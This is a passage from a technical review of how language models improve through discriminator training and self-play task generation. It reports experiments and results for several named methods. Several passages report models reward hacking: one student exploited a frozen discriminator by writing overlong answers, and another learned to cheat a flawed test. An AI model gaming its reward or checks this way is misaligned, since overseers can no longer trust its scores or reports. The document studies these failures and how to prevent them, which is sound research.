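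Critics of this view reply that a judge can improve along with the model it scores. A model that gets better at mathematics should also get better at marking mathematics, and co-trained judges are an attempt to use this. Song's team found some support for the idea. On mathematics problems, models trained with more computation closed a larger share of the gap to perfect accuracy by checking themselves. But the team also found that a given checker helped less as the model it checked became stronger, because the remaining errors were harder to detect, which means a judge has to improve to stay equally useful.

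He and colleagues provide more direct evidence for the reply. They trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and had each model mark its own solutions. After about 200 steps the marks became less accurate as the model learned to exploit them. Their accuracy then recovered, while the true success rate kept rising. In another run, a model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

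Countdown is a favourable case, because marking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. The experiment doesn't show that a model judging essays would recover the same way. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* treats it as an open question whether training judges alongside the loops they supervise will stabilise those loops or compound their errors.

### Where the three views part

The three views lead to different expectations on three questions that experiments can address.

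| Question | Open-ended view | Data-bound view | Outside-check view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a learned discriminator raise a language model's ability? | Yes, and it can keep doing so as both improve | Only up to the level of the examples it treats as real | Yes, as far as it can tell better answers from worse ones |
| Do loops that set their own tasks keep gaining? | Yes, while new tasks expose new weaknesses | Not if they reward resemblance to a fixed source; the argument doesn't cover loops that reward correct answers | Yes, while a reliable check can mark the answers; otherwise they stall or get worse |
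| Do gains speed up later gains? | They can, if a better model is also a better opponent and judge | No, because the signal fades as the model approaches its data | Only if each gain also makes later improvements easier to find or check |

The outside-check view would be hard to defend if a loop scored only by the model's own votes or judgments kept improving on independent tests for many rounds. The open-ended view would be less plausible if loops with reliable verifiers and a steady supply of varied tasks still levelled off early.

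## What happens when language models are trained against a discriminator

The three views disagree first about whether a learned discriminator can make a language model more capable. Early attempts to train GANs on text achieved little. Since late 2025, several research groups have tested the idea by rewarding a model for answers that a discriminator can't tell from those of a stronger model or a human expert. Models trained this way usually improve more than models trained to copy the example answers, but none has clearly surpassed the model or expert that wrote the examples.

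### Why text resisted GANs

An image generator can make a pixel slightly brighter, so it can use the discriminator's gradient to improve each image. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word and draws one word at random according to those probabilities. It can't move "cat" slightly toward "dog", and a tiny change in its parameters usually leaves the drawn word the same. Backpropagation therefore can't carry the discriminator's gradient back through the draw.

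SeqGAN (Yu and colleagues, 2017) used the discriminator's score as a reward instead. The generator writes whole texts, the discriminator scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring texts more likely. This needs no gradient through the words, but a score provides much less information than a gradient would. A score of 0.3 for a text of 100 words doesn't show which words were at fault. *Branch-GAN* (Carlsson, Broberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers tried to compensate, for instance by averaging the scores of several texts or scoring a text after every word. Most also trained the generator on ordinary next-word prediction first.

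Generating text during training is slow as well. In ordinary training, a transformer predicts every word of an existing text in one pass through the network, because all the preceding words are already there. But writing 100 new words takes 100 passes, one after another.

Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Are GANs overkill for NLP?*, proposed a more fundamental reason. GANs are useful for images partly because they don't require computing the probability of an image, which is often hard. For a language model, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, so ordinary training can raise the probability of real text directly. They argue that training against a discriminator pursues the same goal indirectly.

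Consider a model that draws each word independently of the others. The direct way to fit it is to count how often each word occurs in real text. The adversarial way is to generate some text, notice that "the" is too rare in it, raise the probability of "the", and repeat until no word's frequency gives the generator away. Both end with the same probabilities. The same holds for any model of the form q(x) ∝ exp(Σ θᵢfᵢ(x)), where the features fᵢ might be word counts or the outputs of a network's last hidden layer. As θᵢ rises, the average log-probability of real text changes at the rate

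average of fᵢ over real text − average of fᵢ over generated text

The size of this difference is also the advantage a discriminator gets from using feature fᵢ alone. When the probability of real text is at its maximum, the difference is zero for every feature, so none of them helps a discriminator.

This equivalence holds only if the generator and discriminator have similar capacity. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of modelling people's ages as equally likely from 0 up to some limit. Maximum likelihood sets the limit at 119, the age of the oldest person alive, because any lower limit would give that person's age zero probability. About 17% of the generated people are then 100 or older, which a discriminator would easily detect, so a lower limit would fool it more often.

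The *Branch-GAN* experiment suggests that writing convincing text and predicting real text are different goals in practice too. Carlsson and colleagues trained Pythia, an open language model with a billion parameters, both to predict text as usual and to write many short continuations that a discriminator would score highly. Human raters then compared its continuations of Wikipedia passages with the original text. Ordinary Pythia lost 84% of these comparisons, while the adversarially trained version lost 34%, tied 54% and won 12%. But its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 51. The two versions also used different rules for choosing words, so the training may not account for all of the improvement in the ratings.

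### Generative Adversarial Distillation

At Microsoft, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, returned to SeqGAN's idea with much stronger models. They used it for distillation, with OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and open models as the students. The teacher supplied only written answers, so a student couldn't copy its probabilities. The usual method in this situation is supervised training, in which the student learns to predict the teacher's answers word by word. Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) adds a discriminator:

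1. Collect the teacher's answers to 200,000 prompts from real chats.
2. Warm up both networks for one pass through the data. The student learns to predict the teacher's answers. The discriminator, a copy of the student with an added output for a score, learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's.
3. Have the student write eight answers to each prompt, and score them with the discriminator.
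4. Adjust the student to make the answers with above-average scores more likely.
5. Train the discriminator on pairs of answers, one from the teacher and one from the student, using the same paired loss as R3GAN.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for two more passes through the data.

Step 4 uses a common reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, which converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

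If four answers score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the first answer less likely and the last one more likely.

Ye and colleagues tested the students on 500 other chat prompts, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher scored 51.7.

| Student | Before | After supervised training | After GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
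| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

GAD also helped on three other sets of prompts, where supervised training sometimes lowered the score. Supervised students reused more of the teacher's exact phrases but scored lower, which suggests that they partly learned its wording.

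The team also tested whether the discriminator has to keep learning. They trained a discriminator on a student's answers, froze it, and used it to reward the student. After about 300 steps the student was reward hacking, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the teacher's averaged 329. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning. This is good evidence that updating the discriminator prevents at least the crudest kind of reward hacking.

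The balance between the networks affected the results, as it does in image GANs. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 when both networks were warmed up, 49.0 without the discriminator's warm-up, and 49.7 without its own. Without the student's warm-up, the discriminator could probably separate its answers from the teacher's too easily. A discriminator larger than the student gave slightly worse results.

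### What GPT-4o's scores can show

GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each prompt, then marked both that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The reported score is the student's mark as a percentage of the two marks combined, so 50 means a tie with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o always gave itself an 8, the student's score of 52.1 would correspond to a mark of about 8.70 and the teacher's 51.7 to about 8.56, a lead of about a seventh of a mark for the student. On the three other sets of prompts, the student led by 0.6 to 1.7 points, or at most a little over half a mark on the same assumption. Ye and colleagues give no margin of error for these scores.

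There are other reasons to doubt that the student surpassed its teacher. The researchers chose which saved copy of the student to report partly by its GPT-4o score, an advantage the teacher didn't have. The student's answers averaged 439 tokens, a third longer than the teacher's, and language-model judges may score longer answers higher. On one of the other sets of prompts, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.0 before any distillation and its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 49.9, so that test can't show whether distillation closed a gap in ability.

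The scores are better evidence that GAD beats supervised training, because both methods started from the same models and the same judge scored their answers. Human raters also preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in nearly all the comparisons with the untrained and supervised students. The raters did not compare any student with the teacher.

### Remembering earlier answers

GAD's discriminator trains only on the student's latest answers. If the student stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer, the discriminator trains only on refusals and may forget how to recognise invented facts. The student can then start inventing facts again, much as a collapsing GAN cycles between kinds of image. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) takes half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 recent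 comparisons. The student still learns only from its new answers.

They illustrate the effect with two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time, and the current student gives it 20% of the time. An ideal discriminator's score is the logarithm of the density ratio, so A's lead over B is

log(0.8 / 0.2) − log(0.2 / 0.8) = log 16 ≈ 2.77

Suppose that the student's earlier answers, stored in the pool, were half A and half B. An even mix of old and new answers is 35% A and 65% B, and the lead falls to

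log(0.8 / 0.35) − log(0.2 / 0.65) ≈ 2.01

A still scores higher, but a temporary shift in the student's behaviour changes the reward less. With only two kinds of answer, A's smaller lead wouldn't change the student's training, because GRPO divides the lead by the standard deviation of the scores. The pool can affect the student only by changing the order of the scores or their relative spacing, and the relative spacing can change only if there are at least three kinds of answer.

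The pool raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, for two students and three judges. The table shows the averages for the Qwen student with 7 billion parameters, where 50 again means a tie with a reference answer.

| Judge | Before | Supervised training | GAD | GAD with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
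| Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |

All three judges favoured the pool on every set of prompts, for both students. Ma and colleagues caution that these 24 comparisons aren't independent, because they share prompts and reference answers. The discriminator was also steadier with the pool. In one run, its accuracy fell below chance (50%) once, compared with six times without the pool.

GAD's lead over supervised training in the table also depends on the judge. It was 1.9 points with Gemma as the judge and only 0.1 with Qwen3.5. The comparison leaves out the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, so it can't show whether a student outperformed it.

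*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes another weakness, which a pool doesn't fix. The paired loss only requires the discriminator to score the teacher's answer above the student's, so the discriminator can give all the student's answers nearly the same score. Scores of 3.99, 4.00, 4.00 and 4.01 lead to the same advantages as 2, 4, 4 and 6, so if the tiny differences are noise, the student learns from them as strongly as it would from real differences.

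### Learning to reason from expert answers

Chat scores mix helpfulness, style and accuracy, so tasks with right answers are a better test of ability. The relevant method is adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016 for control tasks. A discriminator compares an agent's behaviour with an expert's, and the agent is rewarded for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

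*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), presented at ICML in 2026, adapted training against a discriminator to reasoning in a method called RARO. The training data contain questions and expert answers but no reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. A critic, which is the same model in a second role, sees the question, the expert's answer and the model's answer. It reasons about them, then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.

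In the two mathematical tasks, the model earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake, so it does best to declare a tie unless its pick is more than 55% likely to be right.

| Task | Model size (billions of parameters) | Before | Supervised training | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
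| Countdown | 1.5 | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath | 1.5 | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath | 3 | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath | 7 | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against expert poems | 7 | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | No verifier exists |

In the version of Countdown used to test RARO, the target is always 24. For 19, 11, 48 and 6, one solution is 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). The model trained with RARO learned to try combinations and reject those that came out too high or too low, although it had never seen an expert do this. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens for reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096. The supervised model stayed at 40.7% regardless of the token limit. RARO made better use of the same expert answers because the model could search for reasoning that led to them.

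The results also fit the outside-check view. On Countdown, where answers are easy to check, RARO came within 3.3 points of training with a verifier. The gap was 6.7 to 9.6 points on DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem again. RARO also needed more training steps on Countdown than training with a verifier did, because the critic first had to learn to recognise good answers.

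Poetry has no verifier, so GPT-5 compared each of the model's poems with a published poem used as the expert answer. A model as good as the experts would win about half of these comparisons. The rewards of the model and the critic rose and fell repeatedly during training, though quality improved overall. Cai and colleagues liken these swings to image GANs whose discriminators overfit to temporary flaws in the generator's output.

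### The same failures as in image GANs

Cai and colleagues tested which parts of RARO mattered by removing them one at a time and retraining the smallest model on DeepMath. Most of the parts counter a failure known from image GANs.

| Part removed | Accuracy | What happened | Related GAN problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | Accuracy rose steadily | |
| Pool of past answers | 35.4% | The model cycled through tricks, and the critic ended up declaring only ties | The two networks circle without progress |
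| Critic's reasoning | 35.9% | The critic declared only ties, so no answer earned more than another | The discriminator gives no useful signal |
| Comparison with the expert's answer | 36.9% | Rewards varied widely | Scoring samples separately makes training less reliable |
| Tie option | 38.6% | Accuracy fell | At equilibrium, the discriminator can only guess |
| Sharing one model between both roles | 39.4% | Accuracy fell slightly | None |

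Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the last two differences could be due to chance. The pool and the critic's reasoning made the clearest difference. Without either of them, RARO did no better than supervised training, which reached 35.7%.

The pool was important here, which supports Meta's result because the two teams used different tasks and different kinds of discriminator. Neither experiment used a gradient penalty, the most reliable way to stop the circling in image GANs. A language model's output consists of separate words, so the penalty has no direct equivalent for the finished text.

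### When a discriminator can replace a verifier

If a question has one right answer and the expert always gives it, an ideal discriminator would assign zero probability to any wrong answer having come from the expert, so it would work as a verifier. In practice, recognising the expert's style may be easier for a discriminator than judging whether the answer is right.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found this problem in bug fixing, using 22,000 faulty programs with fixes written by people. A model trained only against a discriminator learned to make small edits, as people do, but training didn't make its fixes correct more often. When they multiplied the discriminator's score by the result of a program test (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. Training with the test alone reached a similar accuracy, but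 the model tended to rewrite whole programs.

A discriminator can also help when the verifier has a flaw. When the test in a version of Countdown could be cheated, a model trained using only that test learned to cheat. Adding a discriminator raised the share of genuine solutions from 20% to 60%. The demonstrations contained no cheats, so the discriminator could flag cheating answers that passed the test, while the test caught wrong answers that the discriminator missed.

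Another remedy is to limit what the discriminator can learn from style. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) gives the discriminator only text features that an engineer has chosen. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) changes the labels instead. It labels the model's reasoning as good if it reaches the expert's answer, and adds expert reasoning with deliberate errors as bad examples, so the discriminator cannot succeed just by recognising who wrote the text.

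Training against a discriminator beat supervised training in seven of nine combinations of model and test, though the expert's answers in effect served as an answer key. Accuracy depended heavily on how often the discriminator scored the reasoning. On school mathematics problems, one model reached 85.8% with a single score at the end, compared with 70.1% for supervised training. With a score for every token, its accuracy fell to 38.4%. Fanconi and colleagues warn that the learned reward can keep rising while accuracy doesn't.

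The best results without a verifier come from *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026). Its judge is a separate language model that is given only an answer, not the reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer comes from the reference set. That probability is the generator's only reward. The judge's training pauses whenever its accuracy gets too high, which keeps it from getting too far ahead of the generator.

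On multiplication of four-digit numbers, this matched training with a verifier. On a programming version of Countdown, a judge with 32 billion parameters did better than a verifier after 4,000 training steps, although the verifier runs were shorter. Larger judges gave better results, whereas in GAD a larger discriminator had not helped. This may be because recognising a correct calculation is the hard part of these tasks, while in chat a stronger discriminator mainly gets better at identifying who wrote the answer. The answers here were numbers, short expressions and chemical formulas, which can vary little in style.

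Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for research grants from their titles alone. Scientists found it harder to tell this model's abstracts from real ones than to tell those written by leading language models. This shows that the model's abstracts resembled real ones more closely, but it doesn't show that the proposed research was any better.

### Has any model passed its demonstrators?

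In most of the tasks with right answers, the model could not surpass the demonstrators because their answers were all correct. Cai and colleagues kept only the Countdown problems that GPT-5 had solved, DeepMath came with an answer key, and the reference answers for multiplication were exact. When a discriminator does better than a verifier on such a task, it is the more effective training signal, but the model still makes mistakes that the reference answers do not contain.

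Where a model could have surpassed its demonstrators, it usually fell well short. RARO's poems won 25% of comparisons with published poems. The best stories from Damani and colleagues won 22% of comparisons with stories by people, even though the model's training also included a judge's preferences. The only apparent exception is GAD, whose largest student scored 0.4 to 1.7 points above GPT-5-Chat on all four sets of prompts. Those leads are small and all come from one judge, which may favour longer answers, so they don't establish that the student surpassed GPT-5-Chat.

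Training against a discriminator can improve a language model, often by more than supervised training on the same examples. The results do not yet support the open-ended view's stronger claim that competition can keep improving the model. They fit both the data-bound view and the outside-check view, because none of the experiments tests one against the other.

A better experiment would use a demonstrator that is often wrong. It might solve 60% of a set of puzzles, with some errors scattered and others caused by one consistent mistake, such as misapplying a rule. The researchers would leave the wrong answers in the training data and use a verifier only to score the finished models. They would compare a model trained against a discriminator with a supervised one, both starting from the same model, which solves well under 60%. They should also test the supervised model at low temperature, since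 it can beat the demonstrator without a discriminator by averaging out scattered errors.

The puzzles with the consistent mistake would be the most informative, because averaging can't correct an error that the demonstrator always makes. But the discriminator is also a language model and may have learned the right rule in its earlier training, so the researchers would need one set of puzzles with familiar rules and another with invented ones. The data-bound view predicts that the model will repeat the mistake in both sets. On the outside-check view, the model could correct the mistake where the discriminator has already learned the rule, but not where the rule is new. The open-ended view predicts that the model will outperform its demonstrator in both sets, and that it will improve again if its own answers then replace the demonstrator's.

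## How long models that set their own tasks keep improving

Nothing in the design of challenger–solver training limits improvement to what the training data contain, but most experiments have produced short-lived gains. When a model marks its own answers by majority vote, its accuracy usually peaks within two to four rounds and then falls. Systems that draw tasks from documents or keep training their judge have improved for longer, but their runs were too short to show that the improvement lasts.

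### How one round works

In R-Zero, Huang and colleagues start with two copies of one language model and repeat these steps:

1. The challenger writes a batch of mathematics questions.
2. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the reference answer.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the challenger more likely to write the kinds of question that earned above-average rewards.
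4. The updated challenger writes a larger pool of questions, and a filter keeps those on which about half of the solver's answers agree.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the solver more likely to give answers that match the reference.

Other systems use different sources for their tasks and reference answers. Absolute Zero, by Zhao and colleagues, builds each task from a program, an input and the output that Python produces, then hides one of the three. If the program doubles a number and adds 1, an input of 3 gives 7. The solver may have to predict the 7, find an input that produces it, or work out the program from examples. The challenger sees some earlier tasks in its prompt and must produce something different.

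Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) give the challenger only a topic, such as algebra word problems, in *Self-Questioning Language Models*. They check mathematics answers by majority vote and programming answers with five tests that the challenger writes along with each problem.

In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the challenger reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in it. The solver never sees the passage, so it may lack information that the challenger has. If the challenger misreads the passage, the reference answer will be wrong.

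R-Zero trains its two copies separately. The other three systems use one model for both roles, so training either role also changes the other.

### Why medium difficulty pays

Suppose the solver gets a task right with probability *p* and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training compares each attempt with the average reward, which is *p*. A right answer therefore has an advantage of 1 − *p*, and a wrong one has an advantage of −*p*. The average squared advantage measures the strength of the learning signal:

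p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The signal is nearly three times as strong at a success rate of 0.5 as at 0.1 or 0.9. Very easy and very hard tasks also waste more attempts, because when all eight attempts at a task get the same mark, none is better than average and the solver learns nothing. GRPO's rescaling of the advantages narrows the difference in signal strength but doesn't help when all the marks are the same.

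| Success rate | Signal, p(1 − p) | Chance that eight attempts all get the same mark | Challenger's reward in Absolute Zero | In R-Zero | In SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 43% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.28 |

SPICE's reward is exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02), where *v* is the variance of the marks, p(1 − p). Unlike the other two, Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for tasks the solver rarely solves. For R-Zero, the success rate in the table is how often the solver's answers agree with each other.

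None of these rewards shows why a task is difficult. A question with two possible readings can split the solver's answers evenly and earn the full reward in R-Zero. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to SPICE, where a question may look difficult because it is ambiguous or has a wrong reference answer, and training on it may not help the solver.

### What the systems achieved

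The table combines the original results with later tests of Absolute Zero and R-Zero. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran both for 15 rounds. Chu and colleagues compared R-Zero with their own system, J-Zero. A "Base" model has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

| System | Starting model | Outside input | What decides correctness | Length | Gain in percentage points | Later in training |
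|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen Coder, 7 billion parameters | Python | Running the program | 15 rounds in the later test | 10.2 (mathematics and programming) | Rose, levelled off and fell in the later test |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | None | Majority vote | 3 rounds, and 15 in a later test | 6.5 (mathematics) | Peaked at round 2 or round 4, then fell |
| Self-Questioning | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | A topic | Majority vote, or tests by the challenger | 100 steps | 15.7 (multiplication), 16.0 (algebra) | The figures are the best within the 100 steps |
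| SPICE | Qwen3-4B-Base | 20,000 documents | Answer taken from the document | 640 steps | 9.1 (mathematics and general reasoning) | Later solvers did better on an earlier challenger's questions |
| INFUSER | Qwen3-8B-Base | 12,260 textbook excerpts and 800 questions with answers | Answer the challenger writes from the excerpt | 100 steps | 6.2 (general reasoning) | New tasks soon became less useful, but still helped on average |
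| J-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | A judge that others had trained | The judge's score | 10 rounds | 9.5 (tasks with checkable answers), 11.2 (open-ended tasks) | Still rising |

The table doesn't rank the systems, because their gains come from different tests. INFUSER's developers compared several methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B-Base, using four general reasoning tests. R-Zero gained 2.7 points, Absolute Zero 3.2, SPICE 4.3 and INFUSER 6.2. R-Few, which *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes as R-Zero's loop with a few human examples added, gained 4.5. Methods with more outside material did better, although the figures for SPICE and R-Few come from those methods' developers. INFUSER also had an advantage because its 800 questions came from one of the four tests.

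### How much the opponent matters

Freezing the challenger tests how much of the improvement depends on competition. In the Self-Questioning experiments, freezing it removed little of the improvement in mathematics. Accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 79.1% to 93.4% with a frozen challenger and to 94.8% with one that kept learning. On algebra, it rose from 44.0% to 56.3% with a frozen challenger and to 60.0% with a learning one. The challenger's learning mattered more in programming, where it accounted for about two thirds of a 7-point gain. Freezing the challenger in SPICE also slowed the solver's improvement.

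Tasks can also adapt to the solver without an opponent that learns. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) starts from the formula for the best challenger that stays close to the original model:

probability of a task ∝ its original probability · e^(reward/β)

Here β sets how close the challenger must stay. With β = 0.5, the odds of choosing a task with a reward of 1 over a task with a reward of 0.2 rise about fivefold. The method samples tasks directly from this distribution instead of training a challenger. Its results support sampling as a practical alternative, so much of the benefit attributed to competition may come from choosing suitable tasks.

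### The rise and fall of R-Zero

Wang's team measured R-Zero on 500 mathematics problems that it had not trained on, with eight attempts at each.

| Round | Correct on one attempt | At least one correct in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

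By round 15, the model had lost a third of its peak accuracy and almost half of the variety in its correct solutions. The test marked an answer correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so changes in how the model wrote its answers may explain some of the decline. But performance rose, levelled off and then fell with all six methods that Wang's team tested.

Other results are mostly similar. In Chu and colleagues' test, R-Zero and G-Zero, a related method without a judge, both peaked at round 2. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to search for information, found that extra rounds soon brought little or no improvement. *MM-Zero* (2026) is an exception. Its model for answering questions about images was still improving at round 5, though that is only slightly later than R-Zero's latest peak.

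### Why the loops run down

The Self-Questioning team acknowledges that its method cannot correct mistakes that the majority vote reinforces. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) attributes instability in several of these systems to challengers that drift towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a study that argues a loop needs both control over what enters its training data and rewards tied to something real, and predicts collapse without either.

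*R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two gaps in R-Zero's penalty for repetitive questions. The penalty compares only questions from the same batch, so the challenger can repeat the same kinds of question in later batches. It can also generate questions that are worded differently but require the same reasoning. For example, a question about filling a tank and one about painting a fence may need the same calculation.

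Wang and colleagues propose a way to detect when a loop has run out of new material. They train a small language model on one round's questions and answers, then measure how much harder the next round's text is to predict:

gain = average loss on the new round − average loss on the old round

If the small model fits the old round perfectly, the gain equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new round to the old one, plus the change in entropy, a measure of variety. In R-Zero, the gain reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. In all six methods, the gain fell below a warning level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

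The gain can be zero even when the tasks have changed. Suppose half of the old tasks are algebra and half are geometry, and all the new ones are algebra. The divergence is log 2 and the entropy falls by log 2, so the gain is zero even though the geometry tasks have disappeared.

Stopping when the gain stayed low raised the methods' average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%. This prevented the decline but did not extend the improvement. To do that, Wang's team added outside problems similar to those the model had failed, which raised their own method's average mathematics score from 53.6% to 55.7%.

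### Rewarding tasks that help

INFUSER rewards the challenger for tasks that should improve the solver, rather than for tasks of a particular difficulty. At each step, the solver attempts 800 science questions with known answers. The system calculates *g*, the direction in which the solver's parameters should move to do better on them. The challenger then writes questions from textbook excerpts. For each one, the system calculates *u*, the direction in which training on it would move the solver. The challenger's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

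reward = (g · u) / (‖g‖ ‖u‖)

For example, if there are only two parameters and *g* is (3, 4), a task with *u* = (4, 3) earns 24/25, or 0.96. A task with *u* = (4, −3) earns 0, because small steps in that direction neither help nor hurt. The solver trains on the new tasks but never on the 800 questions.

The challenger therefore gains by helping the solver, which makes INFUSER less adversarial than the other systems. The challenger's questions also improved. When Chen and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.4 and the untrained Qwen3-8B-Base, GPT-5.4's lead grew from 5.0 points at the start to 11.9 after 30 steps and 13.6 after 90. Questions that only became more confusing would probably not have widened the gap. Most of the improvement came in the first third of training.

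In single runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, INFUSER raised mathematics scores by 7.2 points, compared with 2.6 with a frozen challenger and 3.3 with a frozen challenger four times the size. The larger challenger led to better results on medical questions and slightly better results on general reasoning, where its broader knowledge probably helped.

Training the solver directly on the 800 questions raised its mathematics score by 6.1 points, 1.1 points less than INFUSER did. On 9,038 other science questions from the same source, direct training reached 38.4% and INFUSER 39.2%. So a small set of good questions with correct answers can provide most of the benefit without a challenger.

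The average reward fell close to zero within about 20 steps but remained slightly positive. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the solver's learning, because once it has learned from a type of task, tasks of that type become less useful. When they froze the solver, the reward rose from 0.00045 to 0.00082, so the challenger could learn to write more useful tasks. This supports their explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the textbooks were also running out of useful material.

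### Training the judge as well

J-Zero's judge would reinforce its own errors if it learned from its own scores. Chu and colleagues instead use pairs of answers that they expect to differ in quality because of how the models produced them:

- The solver's answer should beat the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer.
- An answer that the models assemble from solutions to three to five smaller tasks should beat one that the solver writes in a single attempt.

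The judge learns to score the supposedly better answer in each pair higher, using the same form of paired loss as R3GAN's discriminator. To check the pairs, Chu's team asked Claude Opus 4.8 which answer was better. Claude agreed with 87.9% of the solver–challenger pairs in round 1, but only about 66% later. For the assembled answers, agreement began at 21.1%, passed 50% in round 4 and later reached 70–80%. Training uses equal numbers of both kinds of pair, so Claude agreed with only about 55% of the labels in round 1.

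The judge improved despite this weak start. On RM-Bench, a separate test for judges, its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on pairs where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, which should make reward hacking harder.

Freezing the judge made little difference for three rounds. After that, the version with the frozen judge levelled off, while the full system kept improving through round 10. The version with the frozen judge still achieved most of the full system's gain, with 7.8 of the 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 6.8 of the 11.2 on open-ended tasks.

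The run was short, with only 150 training steps for the solver over ten rounds. The largest gains were in following open-ended instructions, which base models do poorly at first. When Chu's team started from a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions, J-Zero added only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones. The Llama model also differs in size and family, but the result suggests that J-Zero partly reproduces the effects of ordinary instruction training. Its developers describe it as learning "from zero data", but its judge had already learned from preference data.

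### Learning what to mark

In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) train one model to write both the answers and a rubric, a list of marking criteria for each question. A frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters applies the rubric. The model gets a higher reward for rubrics that lead the judge to score its recent answers above its answers from 20 to 100 training steps earlier. Its rubrics became more concrete. For example, the rubric for one geometry problem gave most of the marks for getting an area of 144.

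After 500 steps, the model averaged 69.3% on 12 tests. A version that used rubrics from the same model without rubric training reached 67.5%, and one that trained the rubrics first and then froze them reached 68.3%. These leads are small compared with the effect of the judge's size, which alone moved the result between 66.5% and 69.3%.

A fixed reward model did much worse, at 59.7%, even though it was far better than EvoLM's rubrics at picking the better of two existing answers (86.4% against 46.0% on one test). How well a judge rates a fixed set of answers is evidently a poor guide to how well it holds up when a model is trained against it.

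EvoLM depends on recent answers being better than older ones. If the model began to get worse, the training would reward rubrics that scored the newer, worse answers higher. The final scores show that this did not ruin a 500-step run, but not whether it would ruin a longer one.

### New ability or better use of old ability

Some of these gains may come from sharpening, which makes a model more likely to give right answers it already gave sometimes. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

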